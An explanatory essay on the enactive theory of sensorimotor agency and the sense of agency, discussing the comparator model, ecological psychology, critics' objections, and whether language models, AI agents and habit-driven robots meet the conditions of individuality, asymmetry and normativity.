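The system and its environment affect each other under a set of conditions *Q*. During some interval *T*, the system also changes a subset *p* of these conditions, which the environment typically does not do. For example, a diver uses a few muscle movements to go from standing on solid ground to falling freely.

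Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they answer to no norm of the patient's, so they are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues compare several cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
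| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism rebuilds itself, which makes the bacterium an individual and, as with any autonomous system, makes some surroundings better for it than others. It also regulates its interaction with those surroundings by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, so that it tends to move towards nutrients and away from poisons.

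Barandiaran and colleagues then define an agent without reference to chemistry, as an autonomous system that modulates its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain the system. The processes that make up the system could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops or social habits. Life is therefore sufficient for agency but not necessary, and an agent could be made up of skills.

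### Why survival is not enough

A movement can be dexterous, a posture awkward or a walk elegant without affecting the person's survival. The book's sixth chapter, *Sensorimotor agency*, therefore starts from the interests beyond survival that guide animals with rich sensorimotor lives.

Barandiaran has argued against the enactivist slogan that cognition is the same thing as life. If an experimenter induced thirst artificially, the thirsty person would intend to drink, even if the water did nothing for her body. Backgammon takes skill but contributes little to metabolism, and people can even learn how to kill themselves. Conversely, breathing and the growth of roots towards moisture serve survival, but it seems odd to call them cognitive. Barandiaran concludes that mental life has its own form of self-maintenance, which depends on a living body but does not reduce to the body's production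 of itself. The cases show that a person's goals can differ from what her survival requires, but not that the additional goals come from a self-maintaining network of skills, since evolution or culture might supply them instead.

Barandiaran locates this self-maintenance in a loop that runs through the body and its surroundings. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work gave rise to the enactive approach, had described the nervous system as a closed network in which neural activity leads only to more neural activity. That description fits badly with a theory on which perceiving consists in dealing with the world. Barandiaran and his co-workers simulated a two-wheeled robot that moved towards a light and whose "brain" consisted of the changing relation between two oscillators. They recorded its sensory input and played it back to an identical robot, whose own movements no longer affected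 what it sensed. The freely moving robot's internal activity kept to a distinctive pattern, even when they added noise. In the other robot, tiny differences in the starting state were enough to make the activity wander through nearly all its possible states. The pattern therefore depended on the robot's movements shaping its input from moment to moment, as well as on the input itself.

### The argument that a network of skills is an agent

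In *The sense of agency*, Buhrmann and Di Paolo (2017) briefly explain how a repertoire of schemes could meet the three conditions. They begin with precariousness. Skills decay without use and grow stronger with it. In a passage quoted in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, the book says a habit "calls" for its own exercise and becomes more durable through it. Research on skill loss supports this step, but only as a matter of degree. Many people can still ride a bicycle after decades without practice, and Buhrmann and Di Paolo concede that a scheme could be too robust to count as precarious.

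Schemes also depend on one another. Going to work involves picking up the keys, locking the door and driving, and picking up the keys is also part of going out for milk. Buhrmann and Di Paolo, following the philosopher John Dewey, add that links between habits keep each habit from becoming rigid. If schemes sustain one another, they form a network that satisfies the individuality condition. However, the examples show only that schemes support each other, whereas autonomy requires that each scheme would die out without the rest. Nail-biting seems to persist with little support from other habits. It is also unclear where the network ends, because the schemes of two regular dance partners may sustain each other even though the partners are separate agents.

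According to the theory, normativity arises because such a network can be more or less coherent. A scheme may suit its usual setting badly or conflict with another scheme. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place may keep reaching there after seeing someone hide it elsewhere. Piaget described the confusion of children who discover that some letters look the same in a mirror and others do not. For Buhrmann and Di Paolo, whatever lets the schemes regain their balance is good for the agent, and whatever creates tension is bad.

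There is good evidence that such conflicts occur, but the claim that coherence is a norm for the network rests on an analogy with the cell, where failure can mean death. Barandiaran extends the analogy to "mental death", a disruption that permanently destroys the capacity to behave coherently. He derives from it the rule that an agent should behave in ways that sustain its capacity to behave. Most conflicts come nowhere near this limit. For example, a person may both smoke and run for forty years. Coherence also explains clumsiness better than elegance, which seems to depend partly on other people's standards.

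The last step is that the agent regulates itself to preserve its coherence, which would satisfy the asymmetry condition. Here Buhrmann and Di Paolo rely on Piaget's suggestion that schemes adjust to each other and to the repertoire as a whole, as well as to the world. This step has the least support, because the detailed account of equilibration deals with one scheme at a time. Buhrmann and Di Paolo say only that we may speak of agency *when* a network becomes sensitive to its own coherence and guides its changes accordingly. Barandiaran, too, finds it reasonable to assume that a single dominant habit will not control behaviour in a sufficiently interconnected bundle of habits. Neither argument rules out the possibility that each adjustment only repairs the scheme in difficulty, with coherence as a side effect. The abstract of *Sensorimotor agency* also claims only that a network of schemes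 *can* satisfy the conditions, and that this is compatible with existing theories of development and of how behaviour is organized.

In the book, agency at the level of skills depends on the agency of the organism and on social agency, and affects both in turn. The living body limits which habits a person can have, and habits of diet and hygiene affect the body. Neither speaker fully controls a conversation, so the active source can shift between them from moment to moment. People can also apply social skills to themselves, as when they use inner speech to control what they do. Buhrmann and Di Paolo leave open exactly how the biological and sensorimotor levels fit together. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still defends such a layered view and traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

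### From self-concern to experience

Explaining agency does not by itself explain experience. Thompson had called this the "body-body problem", the problem of relating the living body that biologists study to the body as a person lives it from within. Buhrmann and Di Paolo argue that a sensorimotor agent has a stake in its own stability and evaluates its circumstances as good or bad for itself. This gives it a perspective, they reason, and a system with a perspective can have experiences. They accept that even single cells have a minimal form of sentience, but in their view sensorimotor agents can also experience actions as their own.

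This argument depends largely on the word "perspective". A bacterium has a perspective in the sense that its organization makes sugar good for it, but it does not follow that anything feels good to it. Buhrmann and Di Paolo raise a similar objection to theories that explain the sense of agency by comparing signals. If computing a mismatch were enough, they argue, thermostats would experience agency. One can equally ask why a network that corrects its own imbalances should feel anything. They reply, in effect, that they want descriptions of experience and accounts of the underlying processes to constrain each other, as Varela proposed, and are not trying to reduce experience to processes. On this more modest reading, they have proposed what kind of thing the subject of experience might be, but have not shown why it must have experiences.

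### The comparator model and its difficulties

The sense of agency, the subject of the book's seventh chapter, is usually a faint background feeling. It differs from the judgement that one did something. In anarchic hand syndrome, a patient's hand performs purposeful actions, such as turning a doorknob, against the patient's will. One man knew that he was moving his hand, but said, "It just doesn't feel like me." The sense of agency also differs from the sense that a body is one's own, since someone who is pushed feels her own body move without feeling that she started the movement.

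The leading explanation is the comparator model, which the psychologist Chris Frith and others developed from theories of motor control. When someone presses a light switch, her brain produces a motor command and sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts the movement's effects. If the light comes on as predicted, the match makes her experience the event as her own doing. A mismatch suggests an outside cause. In Frith's version, the feeling of being in control comes from a second comparison, between the predicted state and the desired one.

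Buhrmann and Di Paolo take several objections from work by Matthis Synofzik and co-authors. People attribute the same mismatch sometimes to themselves and sometimes to the world, so some further process must interpret it. The brain also needs some way of telling which movements are its own before it can learn what they do. Other objections come from cases where people feel agency even though the comparator should lack the signals it compares. Some amputees feel that they are moving a phantom limb. In the "helping hands" experiment by Daniel Wegner and Betsy Sparrow, participants kept still while another person's hands moved where their own would normally appear, and reported a strong sense of agency for those movements.

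These cases are less decisive than they look. An amputee may still send commands to the missing limb, in which case there would be a copy to compare. The helping-hands result also creates a problem for Buhrmann and Di Paolo, who hold that a person can misjudge whether she made a movement but cannot have the basic feeling of agency for a movement she does not make. If the participants had that feeling, this claim is false. If they only judged that they were in control, the experiment does not count against the comparator model as an explanation of the feeling.

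### Acting as keeping schemes in balance

Buhrmann and Di Paolo propose instead that a person feels like the author of an action when the schemes she is using cope smoothly with the situation. Using a scheme helps to maintain the network that makes her an agent, so in their view she does not need to check whether the action is hers. We usually notice our agency only when something disturbs it, and the kind of disturbance determines which part of the feeling we lose. If a basketball is flat or the player's arm is injured, she meets an obstacle and loses the sense of controlling her movement. If she dribbles correctly but a loose floorboard sends the ball astray, she meets a lacuna and loses the sense of achieving the result. She feels the work of restoring the balance as effort.

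The distinction between an obstacle and a lacuna depends on how one divides an activity into stages, so researchers would have to fix the stages in advance to use the theory to predict which feeling a player will lose.

Intention and initiation depend on how one scheme comes to dominate the others. Someone at a desk might reach for a glass of water or for the computer mouse. Buhrmann and Di Paolo picture the brain activity that supports each scheme as a peak, which can be raised by thirst, for example, or the sight of the glass. When one scheme begins to dominate, it already affects the rest of the network, and the person experiences this readiness as an intention. A tennis player who intends to return a serve has prepared her body for the stroke but remains sensitive to where the ball will go. Once the scheme passes a threshold and engages the muscles, the alternatives drop out and later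 schemes, such as running to the net, become easier to activate. She experiences this commitment as starting the action. Researchers can measure commitment in simulated agents by stopping the simulation just before a choice, changing the surroundings slightly and seeing how much the choice changes. In some models, commitment fluctuates as the choice approaches instead of rising steadily.

The distinction between intention and initiation matters most for delusions of control in schizophrenia. Patients with these delusions follow an experimenter's instructions, know what they intend and do not try to stop their movements. Yet they insist that something else is moving them, such as a computer implanted in their brain. Frith and his co-authors suggest that the prediction of the movement is faulty or unavailable, so the movement seems to come from outside. Buhrmann and Di Paolo suggest instead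 that the scheme runs normally but has lost its usual influence on the rest of the network, so the patient makes the intended movement without the accompanying commitment. They note that this fits Frith's speculation that part of the parietal cortex is overactive in some patients because other regions modulate it abnormally.

### Two predictions and the evidence so far

If one scheme no longer prepares the next, patients with delusions of control should have trouble with rapid sequences of unfamiliar actions, even though they can perform each action normally. Buhrmann and Di Paolo knew of no experiment that tested exactly this, but they cite a 2003 study by Yvonne Delevoye-Turrell and colleagues, who found that patients with schizophrenia had difficulty sequencing motor actions. This finding is encouraging, but it came more than a decade before the prediction. A proper test would compare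 patients who have delusions of control with patients who do not, because schizophrenia could impair sequencing for other reasons.

Buhrmann and Di Paolo's other prediction is that the sense of agency fades with ordinary repetition. Someone who copies and pastes hundreds of entries should feel most strongly at the start that she is exerting control. This feeling should fade as the routine becomes fluent, before she tires, though she will never feel that anyone else is in charge. They say that the comparator model implies the opposite, because predictions improve with practice and better matches should strengthen the sense of agency. But they also report that, on this model, successful matching goes largely unnoticed, which would allow the feeling to fade as well. Some newer predictive theories tie the sense of agency to the ongoing reduction of error, so on these theories too it should weaken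 once little error remains. Fading alone would therefore not decide between the theories. No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction directly.

*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, still ranks the comparator model among the most influential theories of agency and notes that delayed or distorted feedback consistently weakens the sense of agency. It also reports that researchers are re-examining a main finding behind the model, that sensations people cause themselves feel weaker. In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch (2025) accepts that researchers have largely rejected using one comparator to explain agency over both thoughts and movements, but argues that predictive processing could revive the idea.

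*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge to the comparator model. In each of two experiments, 16 people made quick pen strokes on a tablet to send an invisible cursor to a target, with their arms hidden from view. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. On the comparator model, people feel in control when the result matches what their movement led them to predict, so those who had missed should feel less control when the target turned green. But participants rated their control higher whenever the target turned green, however accurate the stroke had been. In the first experiment, the data favoured a model based on goals over one based on motor predictions by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶. The second experiment included larger misses, in case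 people could not tell a near miss from a hit without seeing their arm, and goals again explained the ratings better.

This supports Buhrmann and Di Paolo's claim that the sense of agency does not require precise motor predictions. It gives less support to their alternative, because on the theory that Schreiner and colleagues favour, people still compare feedback with an internal goal. The participants also rated how responsible they felt for the target's colour, an outcome rather than the movement itself. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) reports that people's insight into their control over a movement did not correlate with their insight into their control over its outcome, and that the two kinds of judgement went with distinct electrical signals from the brain, which is a reason to keep the two apart. Some evidence suggests that a comparator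 contributes to the sense of controlling one's body, but whether it also contributes to the sense of controlling events beyond the body is disputed. The division between movement and outcome resembles the one that Buhrmann and Di Paolo draw between control and achievement, though it does not show that obstacles and lacunae are what disturb control and achievement.

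## Reviews, objections and the question of machines

In *A world-involving theory of agency* (2022), her review of *Sensorimotor Life* in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, Susana Ramírez-Vizcaya calls the book's non-representational version of sensorimotor theory compelling and thinks it shows that alternatives to representationalism are viable. She describes the theory of agency and the experience of action more cautiously, as "thought-provoking". Her one complaint is that enactivists still need to clarify their notion of the environment, which she finds less clear than the book's account of the body. The theory needs an account of both because Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran hold that agency belongs to the relation between a body and its environment.

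The reviewer had ties to Di Paolo. He sat on the committee for her doctoral thesis, *Un enfoque enactivo al yo y los hábitos* (2021), and the author biography for *Sensorimotor Life* lists him as editor-in-chief of *Adaptive Behavior*. Her praise is therefore weaker evidence than her complaint, which critics outside the enactive camp share.

### How an agent gains access to its surroundings

In *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, the philosopher Miguel Segundo-Ortin starts from the book's claim that a scheme includes structures in the environment as well as in the body. If so, he argues, the theory must explain how an agent gains access to the structures its skills require. For example, a cook who knows how to rescue onions from a hot pan can use this skill only if she detects that they are burning. Di Paolo made a similar point in 2019, writing that an agent's powers and sensitivities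 are "only half of the story".

Segundo-Ortin looks for the other half in ecological psychology, the school that James Gibson founded. Gibson held that animals directly perceive affordances, which are opportunities for action, by detecting patterns of stimulation that correspond to them by law. Braking is a well-studied example. Suppose that a driver approaches an obstacle of width *w* at a constant speed *v*. At distance *d* the obstacle fills a visual angle θ of about *w*/*d*, which grows at a rate of about *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

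θ / (dθ/d*t*) ≈ *d* / *v*,

which is the time left before a collision. A car two metres wide and 40 metres ahead fills 0.05 radians. If the driver is closing in at 10 metres per second, the angle grows by 0.0125 radians per second, and the ratio is four seconds. She can pick this up from the expanding image without knowing the car's size, distance or speed.

Buhrmann and colleagues had objected in 2013 that ecological psychologists don't explain where movements come from, and Segundo-Ortin largely agrees. The expanding image specifies how long the driver has, but it does not determine whether she brakes or swerves. He examines two ecological attempts to fill this gap. Edward Reed proposed that cycles of perception and action compete and that intentions emerge from the competition, but he did not establish what decides the outcome. Usefulness for survival cannot be the whole answer, since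 people bite their nails and smoke. Withagen and co-authors proposed that some affordances invite action. However, an affordance can invite only someone who is already exploring her surroundings, so this account presupposes an agent. Segundo-Ortin would therefore use the book's network of habits to explain which action an agent takes, and Gibson's information to explain how she carries it out.

Di Paolo and colleagues are wary of such a merger. They argue that real environments are so rich that perceiving always involves a massive reduction to what matters to the agent. They also suspect that describing perception as gathering and using information retains a functionalist picture of the mind. Segundo-Ortin replies that Gibson had already defined the environment relative to the perceiver. A glass is graspable for a person but not for a cat, and a step may stop being climbable as someone ages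 or tires. Electromagnetic fields carry information for sharks but not for people. He adds that detecting a pattern does not mean taking in a message and processing it.

These replies answer the charge that ecological psychologists explain perception from the environment alone, but they do not show that a lawful pattern exists for everything an agent responds to. Even in the braking example, the ratio is exact only at constant speed, and it gives too short a time once the driver brakes. A law that links a colleague's face to his irritation is even harder to find.

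The book's theory also explains more about access than Segundo-Ortin allows. The sensorimotor environment is a lawful relation between movement and sensation, and the simulated agent of 2013 distinguished the bumps by using a variable much like Gibson's. The theory lacks an inventory of the variables that guide real skills, and ecological psychologists have methods for finding them. Di Paolo has acknowledged that enactivists said little about the environment, but he attributes this to their priorities rather than to a lack of concepts.

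Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, doubt that dividing up the work is enough, because the two schools treat experience differently. Gibson's followers explain how perception guides action but give the feeling of perceiving little role in their explanations, while enactivists begin with the body as a person experiences it. Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi want ecological models to include felt experience among the things that shape behaviour, and enactivists to take account of the relations in the world that people perceive directly.

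What counts as the environment also depends on what counts as the body, and enactivists describe the body in two ways that are hard to combine. It is a unity that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, yet it survives only by exchanging matter with them. As Netland (2022) points out in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, the book calls this a "primordial tension", since complete closure and complete openness would both be fatal. A human body is also not a single self-maintaining system. Varela counted the nervous system and the immune system as autonomous networks. A person eating with her family also coordinates her breathing, posture, use of cutlery and manners, which run at different speeds and can interfere with each other. It is therefore hard to say which processes make up the agent, and the same difficulty arises when people and machines work together.

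### Perception without autonomy

Some defenders of the original sensorimotor theory doubt that an account of perception needs a theory of autonomy. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, credit the guided missile of the 2001 paper with "sensing capacities", their name for its mastery of contingencies. A perceiver can use such capacities in many situations and express them in many kinds of behaviour. As in the 2001 theory, full consciousness also requires planning and thought. On this view, the missile is not conscious because its abilities are so limited, not because it isn't alive. A creature might need a self-maintaining body to acquire richer abilities, but that would not make self-maintenance part of those abilities, just as the scaffolding used to build a stone bridge is not part of the bridge.

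Degenaar and O'Regan contrast this view with "autopoietic enactivism", which holds that experience consists partly in the self-production characteristic of life. They test the two views on two imaginary cases. One is a living thing whose only abilities, apart from a basic metabolism, are those of a missile guidance system. The other is a robot that walks, talks, shows signs of emotion and writes papers on the mystery of its own consciousness, but runs on batteries and eventually wears out because it cannot rebuild itself. An autopoietic enactivist would have to attribute perceptual experience to the living thing but not to the robot, while Degenaar and O'Regan would do the reverse. They point out that people learn to apply the concept of conscious perception without knowing anything about metabolism.

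They also argue that autonomy, in the enactive sense, is not necessary for experience. If a perfect copy of a person had come into existence by accident a minute ago, its experiences would be no less vivid, even though it had never shaped its own skills. If a drug stopped someone from developing new skills, she would presumably still be able to see.

Netland replies that Degenaar and O'Regan misdescribe the enactivist position they criticize. Enactivists hold that perception requires *adaptive* autonomy, meaning that a self-maintaining system detects when it is heading towards breakdown and acts to prevent it. A network of skills, like a metabolism, could have this property, and the book leaves open whether such a network needs a metabolism even as a means. Netland mainly argues that sensorimotor skill alone does not explain why what we perceive matters to us. Degenaar and O'Regan suggest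 that seeing a friend's sadness may partly consist in a tendency to comfort her. Netland objects that this tendency is what needs explaining, because something about how the friend looks moves us to comfort her.

Netland's correction weakens the example of the battery-powered robot. Under the book's theory, the robot could be an agent if its skills formed a self-sustaining network that it regulated, whatever its source of power. The accidental copy also fits the theory, since its skills would depend on one another and decay without use from the first minute, however they had arisen. The drug is a harder case because someone who could no longer adjust her skills would seem to lose the self-regulation that makes her a sensorimotor agent, yet it would be strange to conclude that she had gone blind. An enactivist could answer that her living body still regulates itself, but then the network of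 skills explains less.

Behaviour raises another difficulty. Netland accepts that perception must show in behaviour, and argues that we recognize perceivers because they respond to things as significant to them. But two robots might behave alike for a year even though one had skills that faded without practice and the other stored its skills permanently. Degenaar and O'Regan could treat them alike. On the book's theory, only the first could be a sensorimotor agent. To keep the behavioural requirement, Netland would need to say what the first robot does that the second does not.

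### People with devices, and groups

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) do not mention being alive, and asks whether a person together with a device could meet them. She takes her test cases from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis, which holds that a person and a tool form one cognitive system if each continuously affects the other. In one, someone solving a problem with a computer program enters a step, reads the result and uses it to choose the next one. Tomczyk argues that this combined system sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it. The person is responsible for all of this, but the processes that carry it out also run through the device.

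Tomczyk extends the argument to groups. Unlike the cells of a body, the members of a group can know how the group as a whole is doing and change their behaviour in response. She concludes that groups can also meet the three conditions, but only because their members are alive.

Her argument gives observers some freedom to choose where a system ends. She takes an example from Fred Cummins, who reconsidered the kitten that Barandiaran and colleagues had ruled out as an agent because its mother was warming it. If we treat the whole cat family as one system, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family seems to qualify as an agent.

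This freedom fits badly with the condition of individuality, and autonomy requires more than mutual influence. Neither a computer program nor its user falls apart when the program is not in use. The book's theory suggests a simpler description, in which the person is the agent and some of her skills include a device. A blind person's skill with a cane exists only when the cane is in use and may weaken without practice, but this does not make the cane and its user a new agent.

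### Language models

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, by Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, compares current AI methods with enactive ideas. On autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and where its standards come from. Their answers for four kinds of system are as follows.

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Source of the standard |
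|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) | No | Labels that people provide |
| Classical planning | Only by checking whether a fixed goal is met | Goals that people specify |
| Feedback control | Yes, by its present distance from a target | A target that people specify |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Yes, over whole courses of action | A reward function that people specify |

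Rafiee and Sutton add that some researchers have gone further, for instance by rewarding a program for improving its own predictions. But they say that no system yet has norms that arise from its own organization.

They classify large language models, which learn to predict text by imitating human data, as supervised learning. Their claim that such models need external signals to evaluate their outputs is out of date. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and models that work as agents check their own reasoning, run the code they write and revise it when a test fails. The test result comes from outside the model, but people also rely on outside feedback, as when a ball player watches where the ball goes.

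Rafiee and Sutton also argue that a video generator that has learned the usual sequence of traffic lights has nothing to fall back on when a light breaks. That may be true of a program that only continues videos. But they present intervening when a pattern breaks as the mark of an enactive system, and a language-model agent already does this when it finds a bug by changing one thing at a time.

Tomczyk sets wholly artificial systems aside, and Rafiee and Sutton do not apply the three conditions to a language model one by one. A language model does badly on individuality because its abilities lie in a file of numbers that ordinary use does not change and that does not decay if nobody runs it. Operators can copy the file, or store it for years and run it again. Adding a memory in the form of notes does not change this, because the notes also last without being used. No part of the system has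 to keep working for the rest to survive, so the system is not precarious in the book's sense.

Interactional asymmetry is less clear-cut. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves the initiative to its users. An AI agent working on a long task decides which files to open, installs tools and writes instructions that it will read later. These actions change some of the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings, much as the 2009 definition requires. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require such changes to help maintain the system, whereas the AI agent's changes serve its task.

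The usual reason for denying that a language model has norms of its own is that people chose its training goals. Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka made a similar argument in 2008, writing that a system that plays no part in its own organization must follow an external design like a railway track. If this argument concerns only where norms come from, it would also deny people norms of their own, since evolution and parents shape human aims. Degenaar and O'Regan note that, on a less demanding conception of autonomy, a system's aims can be its own even if a designer determined them. The book's theory provides a better reason. A norm belongs to an agent if breaking it threatens the network that makes up the agent. When a language model writes a faulty program, it may detect and correct the fault, but its abilities would survive just as well if it did not.

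### Habit-driven robots

The habit-driven robots of Egbert and Barandiaran are far less capable than a language model but come closer to individuality. In the 2022 version, their habits are precarious, but only because the programmers included a rule that deletes records the robot no longer revisits. A habit that lapses is really lost within the simulation, and the theory's definition of autonomy does not depend on what a system is made of. Both points weigh against the possible objection that this decay is artificial. A more serious shortcoming is that one self-sustaining habit is not yet a network of habits that depend on each other.

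The robot meets the other two conditions less well. It moves by itself, and its movements change which records survive, but it does not alter its situation in order to protect a habit. A habit can succeed or fail by its own standard, which is whether it continues. But the robot does not detect that a habit is fading, so it lacks the adaptivity that Netland describes. Woolford and Egbert's network of controllers comes closer because it responds to disruptions, though only after they occur and within a structure that its designers fixed.

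None of this rules out an artificial agent. Di Paolo and Iizuka suggested that artificial autonomy might be possible without a fully self-producing system. Tomczyk thinks that designers would have to leave a system considerable room to produce and maintain itself, and that the result would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and mention its battery, hardware and learned competence as candidates for what it would maintain. A robot that recharges itself maintains something like a metabolism. For sensorimotor agency, which the book adds to biological agency, the relevant candidate is learned competence. Engineers would have to build a machine whose skills depend on one another and fade without use, and which detects emerging conflicts between those skills and changes its behaviour to keep them working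 together.
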